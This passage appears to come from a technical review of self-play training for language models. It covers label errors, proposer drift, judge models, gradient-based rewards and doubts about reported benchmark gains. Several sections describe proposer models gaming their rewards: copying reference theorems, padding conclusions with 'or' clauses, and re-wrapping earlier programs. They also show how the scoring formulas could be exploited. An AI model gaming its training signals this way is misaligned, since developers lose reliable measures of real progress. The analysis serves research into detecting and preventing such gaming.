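CrossFit lowered agreement while raising accuracy. A developer who could see only the agreement rate would conclude that the standard loop worked better. Lost credit also rose, because the solvers disagreed with wrong labels more often. Even with CrossFit, 15% to 18% of the labels were wrong, many more than one would expect from running a program with a single fixed output.

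The two remedies had very different effects on benchmark scores. The researchers tested the main solvers on 1,325 questions from seven public benchmarks and averaged the seven scores. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer from the benchmark, so the scores do not depend on the auditor.

| Method | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.4% | 40.9% |
| Search-R1 | 40.1% | 43.4% |
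| Standard loop | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Six extra samples | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 49.1% | 51.5% |

Search-R1 is an earlier method that trains on questions and answers from existing datasets. CrossFit beat it by 8.7 and 7.8 points, and beat the standard loop by 8.8 and 8.4 points. The gains over the standard loop were largest on questions that require combining several facts. The six extra samples added only about ten correct answers out of 1,325, which could easily be chance.

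Both remedies require much more computing time. Verification increased the reserved time by about 90%, and CrossFit increased it by 72% for the smaller model and 79% for the larger one. Halving the training of the extra solvers reduced CrossFit's increase to 36% and 40%. The researchers tested this shorter version only on a fixed set of questions, where it reduced false agreement almost as much as the full version.

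### Why a separate evaluator is not enough

CrossFit uses separate solvers, trains each on less data and keeps each away from the documents it scores. To find out which of these changes matters, the researchers saved 3,000 questions with their labels and had solvers with different training histories answer them. Since the questions and labels stayed the same, a difference in false agreement could not come from the proposer writing better questions.

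| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Main solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver trained on the documents it scores | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solver, with questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| The same, with half as much training | 0.5% | 0.2% |

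A separate evaluator made little difference when it had trained on labels from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random did not help much either, because questions from one document can end up on both sides. If a document yields four questions, there is a seven in eight chance that the solver scoring one of them has trained on at least one of the other three. Splitting by document removes this overlap and almost eliminates false agreement.

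These results also make it less likely that the auditor's mistakes explain the whole effect. If the auditor had wrongly rejected many correct labels, a solver trained on other documents should still have matched some of them. The audit would have counted those matches as false agreement, but it found almost none.

False agreement was much higher in the full training runs with CrossFit (3.0% and 3.7%) than in this test. The proposer writes different questions in a full run, which may explain some of the gap. The main solver may also contribute, since it still trains on labels from every document and receives 25 of the 43 updates in each round.

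The controls do not show how much of the benchmark gain comes from separating the documents, because they all use the fixed set of questions and the paper reports no full training run with a random split. Such a run would show whether solvers trained on half the questions improve the proposer's choices for some other reason, such as giving a different estimate of difficulty. The averages are taken over steps within a training run, so they do not show how much the results vary between runs.

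Separating documents cannot remove errors that the solvers learned before self-play began, since both extra solvers start from the same model. It may also fail when documents overlap. If two articles repeat the same false date for the bridge and end up in different groups, the solver trained on the first would confirm the error in the second. The researchers suggest keeping connected sources together but have not yet tested this.

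Wei, Ding and colleagues describe another document-based system, DARC, which prepares its questions before the solver's training instead of adapting them as the solver changes. Mistakes the solver picks up later therefore cannot affect the proposer's questions. The labels can still be wrong, because the teacher that guides the solver is given the documents but has the same weights as the solver.

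### When the solver's majority vote is the label

R-Zero uses no documents and takes the solver's most common answer as the label. A wrong label in such a system is therefore an error the solver already makes, and some of its answers match the label from the start. When labels come from documents, the solver's answers may at first differ from a wrong label.

The proposer's reward makes matters worse. If p is the share of answers that match the majority, R-Zero pays

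reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when they all do. This favors questions that the solver finds uncertain, but those are also the questions on which its majority answer is least reliable. As the proposer gets better at earning the reward, the labels can be expected to get worse.

Wei, Ding and colleagues measured this decline in a version of their own system that used R-Zero's reward and had no other guidance for the proposer. In each round, the solver, trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, answered 200 of the generated questions 12 times each. Qwen3.8-Max drafted the reference answers, and people checked every one and fixed any errors. The solver's majority answer was correct for 83% of the questions in the first round but only 65% in the fifth.

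Some of this decline probably comes from harder questions. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the same fifth-round questions to a solver from another version of the system, which recorded recurring mistakes and prompted the proposer to target them. That solver's majority answers were correct 72% of the time. The seven-point difference must come from how the solvers were trained, since the questions were identical.

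A stricter filter raised the figure to 75%. The original filter kept questions on which the leading answer won between 25% and 75% of the votes. The stricter one also required the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With 12 votes, a lead of five to four fails and a lead of five to three passes. This removes questions on which a few different votes would have changed the label, but the researchers acknowledge that a mistake the solver makes consistently can still pass. If eight of the 12 answers share an error, the question passes the filter.

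Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, found a steeper decline with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept questions on which the solver's 16 answers disagreed moderately. The accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 70% in the first round to 35% in the fifth, which they attribute to the questions getting harder.

Majority voting was the comparison method in that experiment. AERO takes the solver's two most common answers, tells the model that each is probably wrong, and has it solve the problem again separately for each one. If both new attempts reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the question is discarded. These labels were more accurate than those from majority voting, but their accuracy still fell from 72% to 51%. Some of the advantage may come from discarding questions, since the discarded ones are likely to be harder.

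| Experiment | Source of labels | Correct in round 1 | Correct in round 5 | How the researchers judged truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Ding and colleagues | Majority vote | 83% | 65% | Answers from a stronger model, checked and corrected by people |
| Gao and colleagues | Majority vote | 70% | 35% | Answers from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Agreement after being told the first answers were wrong | 72% | 51% | Answers from DeepSeek-R1 |

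The two studies used different models, questions and standards of truth, so the gap between 65% and 35% does not show that one system is worse. The human-checked figure is more reliable, because no one checked DeepSeek-R1's answers and it probably made more mistakes as the questions became harder. Some of the generated questions may also have had no correct answer, so some mismatches may be due to bad questions rather than bad reasoning by the solver.

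The model still improved when trained on such poor labels. When Gao and colleagues used majority voting in place of AERO's own method, the model's best average score across nine benchmarks was 46.9, compared with 45.7 before training and 48.5 with the full system. This outcome is milder than the collapse under a self-consistency reward in *Survive or Collapse*, though AERO trained for only five rounds and filtered its questions.

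Adding a small number of outside answers may also help. Yu, Liang and colleagues kept majority-vote labels for generated questions but mixed in questions with existing answers from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from the web. They also showed some of these questions to the proposer as examples. With 1% of the dataset, or about 2,300 questions, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 55.1 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. With 5%, it averaged 56.7. They did not measure whether the labels on generated questions became more accurate, so the improvement may simply come from training on better data.

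## Valid problems that teach the solver little

A checker can confirm that a problem is well formed and that its recorded answer is correct, but not that the problem is worth solving. Suppose the proposer writes a program that multiplies two twelve-digit numbers. The program runs and always returns the same output. A solver working without a calculator might get the product right in one of eight attempts, so the proposer earns 0.875 under the difficulty reward. Training on this problem gives the solver practice at long multiplication, which may do little to improve its programming.

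### Programs that return another program's output

Zhao and colleagues saw a small case of this when they tried to make the proposer's programs harder over time. About half the time, they gave the proposer one to three of its earlier programs and asked for a new program that used all of them, discarding any that didn't. The proposer often just called an earlier program and returned its result unchanged, so if the earlier program reversed a word, the new one did too.

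A near-copy of an existing program passes every check, because it runs, gives a consistent output and uses the required part. It is also about as hard as the original, so if the solver still often fails on the original, the near-copy can earn the difficulty reward again. The researchers saw no significant benefit from the scheme and dropped it. They suggest running both programs and penalising the proposer when the outputs match, but they did not try this. A proposer could get around that rule by adding 1 to the result.

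They also tried rewarding the proposer for complex code, as measured by standard software metrics, and for code that differed from the examples in its prompt. Neither reward helped much. Both depend on how a program is written, which may have little to do with what the solver learns from it.

### A third role that scores problems

The method in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, called Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a model that judges whether each problem is useful. The researchers, at Stanford University, wanted a solver to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in Lean. They used three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, as the proposer, the solver and a judge called the Guide. Each round has four steps:

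1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every proposed theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide compares each proposed theorem with its target and scores its quality.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solved in more than half its attempts. The proposer trains on its own reward.

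The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. The difficulty part is also zero for problems whose solve rates are among the highest 30% in the batch. The Guide's score is

score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

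Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, the simplest kind of conclusion and no redundant premises. Its score is 7. If its solve rate is 0.25, the proposer earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 before the system rescales rewards within the batch. A theorem with a tangled conclusion and a solve rate of 0.125 earns the proposer nothing, although it would rank higher on the difficulty reward alone.

### More problems solved, but fewer targets

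The main run produced more than six billion tokens, or word fragments, and went through the targets over 230 times. To estimate where progress would end, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once:

share proved after C attempts = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting share, M is the number of attempts at which the solver is halfway from R₀ to the ceiling A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, which the researchers reported as 7% above the ceiling for reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

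They then removed parts of the method.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Proposer keeps training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than "No Guide", better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

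Without the Guide, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusions joined several claims with "or". Late in training, these made up over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the targets. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets.

The difficulty reward would favor such theorems because the solver often fails to prove them. Suppose a conclusion joins ten complicated claims with "or" and only one of them is provable. Proving that one is enough to prove the theorem, but the solver has to find it among the other nine. It may succeed only once in eight attempts, and most of the difficulty comes from the nine unprovable claims.

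Without the Guide, the proposer gave the solver more problems it could prove and train on, yet the solver proved fewer targets. The same happened when the proposer saw no target at all. It wrote many hard but solvable theorems, and they gave no advantage over practising on the targets. A developer who tracked only the number of valid problems of suitable difficulty would have ranked these versions above the full method.

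The table also suggests that showing the proposer an unproved target mattered more than the Guide. The target accounts for the whole difference between the "No Guide" version and reinforcement learning alone, and the Guide raised the ceiling by a further 1.6 percentage points. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data from the main run, the ceiling varied by about 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. Neither check measures variation between training runs. The better evidence for the Guide is that the full method was ahead at every point in training.

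Freezing the proposer prevents drift with less compute than adding a judge. But the solver soon mastered the problems the frozen proposer could write, leaving fewer useful ones.

The solver can also cause the proposer's training to fail. With CISPO, a different reinforcement learning method, the solver's attempts at a given problem became nearly identical, so it tended to solve a problem every time or never. The difficulty reward is zero in both cases, which left the proposer with almost nothing to learn from. Self-play then did no better than training on the targets alone with CISPO.

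### What the comparison with a larger model means

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version of the model could prove with four attempts at each. But the smaller model made about 1,600 attempts at each target, eight in each of 200 rounds, and needed only one success for the target to count as proved. It also trained on its successes as it went. The result shows that long training on a fixed set of problems can make up for a smaller model's size on that set, but it doesn't show that the smaller model became the better prover in general.

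Reinforcement learning alone left the 1,346 hardest targets unproved after four million attempts, and self-play proved almost 10% of them within eight million. Some of those successes may come from the extra attempts rather than self-play. These targets were also the ones that a single run failed to prove, and a repeat of that run would probably have proved a few of them.

### Where the Guide's standards come from

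Lean checks the solver's proofs, but nothing checks the Guide's scores. The Guide starts from the same model as the solver and stays frozen throughout training. Its standards come mainly from people. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the problems the proposer wrote, and revised the Guide's instructions to mark down problems with those flaws.

The final instructions specifically penalise conclusions that join unrelated claims with "or". The near-absence of such conclusions in the main run therefore shows that the Guide can apply a rule people wrote after seeing the failure, but not that it would detect a new kind of useless problem.

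OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was a second outside influence. The original model gave its scores in the right format only 54.7% of the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the figure to over 99%. The examples were meant to fix the format, but they also contained scores, so the Guide may have picked up some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

The scoring formula can be gamed. A nontrivial theorem unrelated to its target gets a relevance of 1, and it still scores 4 out of 8 if it has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises. A proposer could also learn to write theorems that score well without helping, since the Guide never tests whether a theorem makes its target easier to prove.

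The researchers found that the solver trained on more of a target's related theorems as it came closer to proving that target. This would happen if the theorems helped, but also if the solver was improving for any other reason, because it would then prove more of the related theorems shortly before it proved the target.

The researchers expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest, but have not tried, training the Guide to give high scores to problems that soon lead to a proof of the target. This would tie its scores to results Lean can check.

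### Comparing a problem with a reference

*CompassPlay* replaces a judge's assessment with a calculated estimate of whether training on a proposed problem would make the solver better at some reference problems.

The calculation uses the gradient of the training loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a correct solution, and the gradient lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. If g is the gradient for a proposed problem and h is the gradient for the reference problems, a small training step of size η on the proposed problem lowers the reference loss by about η × (g · h), where g · h is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists.

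This quantity grows with the size of g even if the direction gets no better, so the method divides by the lengths of both gradients:

reward = (g · h) / (‖g‖ × ‖h‖)

The reward is the cosine of the angle between the problem's gradient g and the reference gradient h, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the model had only two weights and the reference gradient were (3, 4). A problem with gradient (6, 8) points in the same direction and gets a reward of 1. A problem with gradient (40, 0) gets 0.6, even though its dot product g · h is larger (120 versus 50). A negative reward means that training on the problem would probably make the solver worse at the reference problems.

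The method computes g from a solution that the checker has verified, but it still gives no reward for alignment when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The calculation only approximates the solver's training, which uses reinforcement learning instead of imitating the verified solution.

In the programming experiment, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver trained only on programming tasks, using the same setup as *Absolute Zero*. The table shows average accuracy on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks over the last quarter of training.

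| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None, only the solver trains | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Alignment with the reference | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The gains over the difficulty reward are 1.5 and 2.65 percentage points. Given the variation between runs, the coding gain is about three and a half times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance. Computing gradients makes each step about a third slower. After 69 GPU-hours, alignment led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

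The outside information here is the 32 chosen problems and their solutions. They define what counts as progress, so a narrow or badly chosen set would steer the proposer toward problems with the same flaws. The proposer might also learn to write problems whose solutions resemble the reference solutions in wording or layout, if that is enough to align the gradients. The experiments do not test for this.

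### Copying the reference

The proposer had a more obvious way to game the reward in Lean, where the researchers used no outside reference solutions. They gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The proposer could therefore earn a high reward by repeating the theorem.

By round 75, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies of the theorem in the prompt. In an audit of round 39, 77.5% were identical to it except for names and spacing. Lean could not filter out these copies, because a renamed copy of a true theorem is also true. Self-Guided Self-Play leaves less room for copying because its proposer starts from theorems that the solver has not proved. The solver will usually fail all eight attempts at a copy of one of these, so the copy gets no reward.

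To discourage close copies, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the theorems share eight of the ten that appear in either, J is 0.8 and the proposer keeps a fifth of its reward. This kept close copies below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. A proposer could still restate the same theorem in different notation, which would lower J without giving the solver anything new to prove.

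With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 of the same 3,323 targets after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, using 40% less computing time. Progress is slow late in training, so even a small lead in targets corresponds to many rounds. Each method had only one run, and a difference of 21 targets could easily be chance.

In the uncorrected version, the proposer mostly copied, but between rounds 15 and 115 its solver was ahead of the one trained with the difficulty reward by an average of 3.1 targets. The solver in the corrected version was ahead by 13.6, and the one trained with a reward for novelty alone was behind by 7.9. If a proposer that mostly copies can match one rewarded for difficulty, the proposed problems may have contributed little in either of those two runs.

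### Measuring the improvement directly

The most direct way to find out whether a problem is useful is to train the solver on it and check whether the solver improves. *CompassPlay* describes an earlier method, SOAR, that trains a temporary copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests it on reference problems, and rewards the proposer according to the gain in accuracy. This makes it harder for the proposer to earn rewards with copied or cluttered problems, because the problems have to improve the solver's accuracy. A proposer could still earn rewards with problems that help only on the reference set.

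SOAR's drawback is the amount of compute it needs. In the reimplementation reported in *CompassPlay*, each step required 16 short training runs to score 256 problems, and all 64 problems in a group received the same score. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, compared with 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps of CompassPlay, and the solver finished with lower coding accuracy than it had before training. This was a single run, and the reimplementation departed from the original in five ways, so the result is weak evidence of how well SOAR works under its intended settings.

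### Learnable information

The position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* argues more generally that self-play keeps working only if each round's data contain more learnable structure than the last round's.

The definition comes from data compression. To describe a set of data, one can first describe a model of its patterns and then record whatever the model fails to predict. Among all models P within a fixed size and computing budget, let P* be the one that minimises the total length:

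length of P + expected value of log(1 / P(data))

The learnable information in a text is the length of the program needed to describe its patterns, and the remaining information looks random. A page of zeros has almost none of either kind. A page of random digits has plenty of randomness but no pattern to learn. A page of worked algebra has more learnable information than the other two because its patterns take longer to describe. The amount depends on the compute budget, because a pattern that a large model can find may look random to a small one.

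The researchers estimate this quantity by adding up how much the model's loss on each token falls between its first encounter with the token and the end of training. If the loss on a token is 3 bits at first and 1 bit at the end, the token contributes 2 bits. The loss on a random digit is about 3.3 bits both times, so the digit contributes nothing unless the model memorises it.

They applied the measure to the three kinds of task in *Absolute Zero*. Reconstructing a program from examples contained much more learnable information than predicting outputs or inputs. During self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising. This fits their argument but does not establish it, since they did not build a system in which learnable information kept rising and show that the system kept improving.

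The researchers propose three measures. First, the system should exploit tasks that are easier to set and check than to solve, and pass the solver's improvements back to the other roles. Second, the model's size or thinking time should grow as the data become richer. Third, the proposer should look for outside material that suits the solver's current weaknesses, for instance by searching for documents related to its recent mistakes and writing problems that require them. Only the third brings in new information from outside, and the researchers acknowledge that it requires a model to identify gaps in its own knowledge.

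They also acknowledge that learnable information may be useless for the task at hand. A proposer rewarded for learnable information could invent a new secret alphabet every round and ask the solver to decode messages written in it. Each alphabet would be a real pattern that takes effort to learn, but learning it wouldn't help with anything else.

### Novelty as a signal to stop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use the same term for something easier to compute. After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then calculate

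gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

A high gain means that the new text is hard to predict from the old, so the gain measures novelty rather than learnable information in the position paper's sense. A first batch of random digits would produce a large gain even though it contains no pattern to learn.

The ATRI system multiplies the update for each question or answer by the amount that its loss exceeds the previous round's average, or by zero if the loss is below that average. It does not reward novelty directly, and it discourages a strange question more strongly if the question earns a poor reward. The danger is that the labels come from majority votes, as in R-Zero. If the majority is wrong, ATRI reinforces an unusual answer that agrees with it more strongly than a familiar one.

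ATRI also stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Stopping improved accuracy more than the weighting did. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 44.1% with neither feature, 45.2% with the weighting alone, 46.3% with stopping alone and 47.4% with both.

A 15-round run of R-Zero shows the benefit of stopping. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. In eight attempts per problem, the average number of different correct solutions the solver found fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The gain had already reached about zero in round 3. Across six self-play methods, stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3% instead of 39.0%. This was within a percentage point of the best result a developer could have picked by looking at the test scores.

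The rule is easy to apply because it needs no outside answers, but it can detect only problems that lose their value because the proposer starts repeating itself. The proposer without a Guide in Lean instead wrote longer and stranger theorems as training went on, and these might well have kept registering as new.

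## Whether the reported gains are real

Developers usually cite higher benchmark scores after training as evidence that a self-play system works. Higher scores show that the model answers more test questions correctly, but not why. The model may have learned something from the problems it wrote and the checks on them, or training may only have brought out answers and habits it already had.

### What the Absolute Zero Reasoner achieved

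Zhao and colleagues trained the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) only on Python tasks that it wrote itself, starting from one program that returns its input. They tested it on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, and the overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |
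| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7B AZR coder model averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. In mathematics alone, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher, with 41.6 to AZR's 39.1.

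About three quarters of the coder model's overall gain came from mathematics, which it never practised. Practice in reasoning about programs may have improved its mathematics, but the starting scores may also understate what the models could already do. The 14B coder model started at 20.2 in mathematics, below the 7B model's 23.9, although a larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at the subject.

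Some of the benchmarks are also very small. The AIME competition sets for 2024 and 2025 have 30 problems each, and the model gave one answer per problem. The 7B coder model went from two correct answers to six on the 2024 set and from one to three on the 2025 set. Those six extra answers account for 3.3 of the 15.2 points it gained in mathematics.

A later rerun found smaller gains. *CompassPlay* trained the same 7B coder model with AZR's setup and three random seeds. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 53.4 to 60.7, while Zhao and colleagues reported a rise from 54.0 to 72.6. On AMC23, another competition set, the score fell from 45.0 to 43.9 in the rerun but rose from 40.0 to 57.5 in the original. The rerun's figures are averages over steps 150 to 200, and the original model may have trained for longer. Differences in prompts or grading could also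 contribute to the gap.

### What training the proposer added

When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they also trained the proposer. The model had started at 39.8, so 5.6 of the 7.0 points came without any reward for proposing. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty therefore added little. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of self-written problems, though, because the same model still wrote the problems in both cases, and its weights still changed as it learned to solve them.

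Two other changes lowered the score more, to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks as examples and to 43.3 when the system trained only on predicting outputs. Variety in the problems seems to have mattered more than the proposer's reward, although each result comes from a single run. In the *CompassPlay* rerun, the model trained with the difficulty reward scored 1.9 points above solver-only training in coding and 0.3 points below it in mathematics.

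This also limits what AZR's success shows about how well its executor catches faulty problems. If the reward barely changed what the proposer wrote, the executor was never tested against a proposer that had learned to get such problems past it.

### Whether training reaches new problems

A model can score higher because it finds solutions it could never find before, or because it more often gives solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then

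chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before this training, the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers the rate on B to zero.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training made the model five times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve B.

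Chae, Alam and Rastogi made this comparison in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) for 3B and 7B coder models trained with AZR's code. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when k was small and fewer when k was large. The difference at large k was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that self-play narrowed the range of problems the models could solve, though it suggests that self-play did not widen it.

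Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that AZR can't go beyond its base model, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. Training changes the probabilities of answers that the model samples, so an answer with zero probability never earns a reward. But language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability. A second version covers tiny probabilities by showing that one update can multiply them by at most a fixed factor. Over repeated updates, though, these factors compound, and 30 doublings turn one in a billion into near certainty. The proof also treats each problem separately, whereas a real update changes model weights that all problems share, so practice on one problem can make the solution to another more likely.

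Pass@k also has a weakness, because a model with many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, trained models beat their base models at every k up to 1,024. The experiments covered ordinary training on existing problems, not self-play. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain Chae and colleagues' coding results, since a random program rarely passes a benchmark's tests.

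### Harder problems and less varied answers

To see how the proposer changed, Chae and colleagues took 800 output-prediction problems from different points in training and had the 7B model answer each one eight times. The model solved the later problems less often and gave longer responses to them. The proposer therefore wrote harder problems over time, but a problem can be hard without being useful, as in the long-multiplication example.

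The researchers also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices for the next word fragment. Two equally likely options give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 preference gives about 0.08. Entropy fell during self-play in both models. This fits the pass@k pattern, since a model that keeps giving similar answers gains less from extra attempts. In the 3B model, entropy fell less when they froze the proposer. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights.

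In another run, they gave the proposer its highest reward at a solve rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer the critical component for improvement. Their experiments do not isolate its contribution, and the solver-only result from Zhao and colleagues is evidence against their claim.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

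A more serious doubt comes from experiments in which the rewards did not favour right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. *Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Even some rewards that favoured wrong answers raised the score.

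With this model and this benchmark, a self-play system might gain about 20 points even if its checker's verdicts were no better than chance. A large gain is therefore weak evidence that the labels were correct.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word fragment. With a 20% limit, a fragment with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping can therefore reinforce behaviours that are already likely, even when the rewards are random. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often writes code while reasoning, without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses that do this from 65% to over 90%.

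Others doubt that clipping has such a large effect. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training with clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. Gupta and Joshi report a competing explanation, that bad rewards harm strong models less, but they consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) weakens that rival account. Researchers trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after five billion more tokens. Both versions received exactly the same stored responses and the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. The quality of the responses cannot explain the difference, so it must come from something in the model's earlier training.

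### Answers the model had already seen

Another explanation is that the model had memorised the benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

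Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this memory inside the model by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. This would make sense if the model were learning to recall answers at the expense of its general grasp of language. For Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both.

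The researchers then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked how many correct answers this recovered. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, so they place the trigger for recall just before the drop. They could raise or lower the model's performance on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers.

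Their method for identifying leaked problems is loose, however, because it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any it had learned to answer by reasoning. The contrast with Llama and OLMo is more convincing. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorisation as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which matters because many self-play experiments use Qwen3 models.

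Memorisation is a less likely explanation for AZR's results. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of AZR's starting models, so their figures can be compared with AZR's gains.

| Benchmark | Problems Qwen2.5-7B completes exactly from the first 60% | AZR's gain with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7% | 15.0 points |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 6.6 points |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 10.0 points |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 13.2 points |

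AZR gained about as much on the benchmarks that the model could not recite as on those it could, although the two teams used different selections of AMC problems and the AIME sets are very small. The Minerva result also calls for some caution, because Yan and colleagues found that Minerva was one of the two benchmarks where scores changed most under spurious rewards. If the model cannot recite Minerva's problems, something other than memory must cause those changes.

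### Answers in the expected place

Prompt format may explain some of the reported gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower with the official chat template than without it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B is tested with the template, much of its apparent gain from training only brings it back to the score it could already reach without the template.

The measured gain also depends on how the benchmark program finds the answer in a response. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a base model ends its response by saying that the correct answer is B, while the trained model puts B in a box. A program that accepts only boxed answers marks the first wrong and the second right. On 500 science questions, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while one that accepted both forms measured 9.8 points on the same responses.

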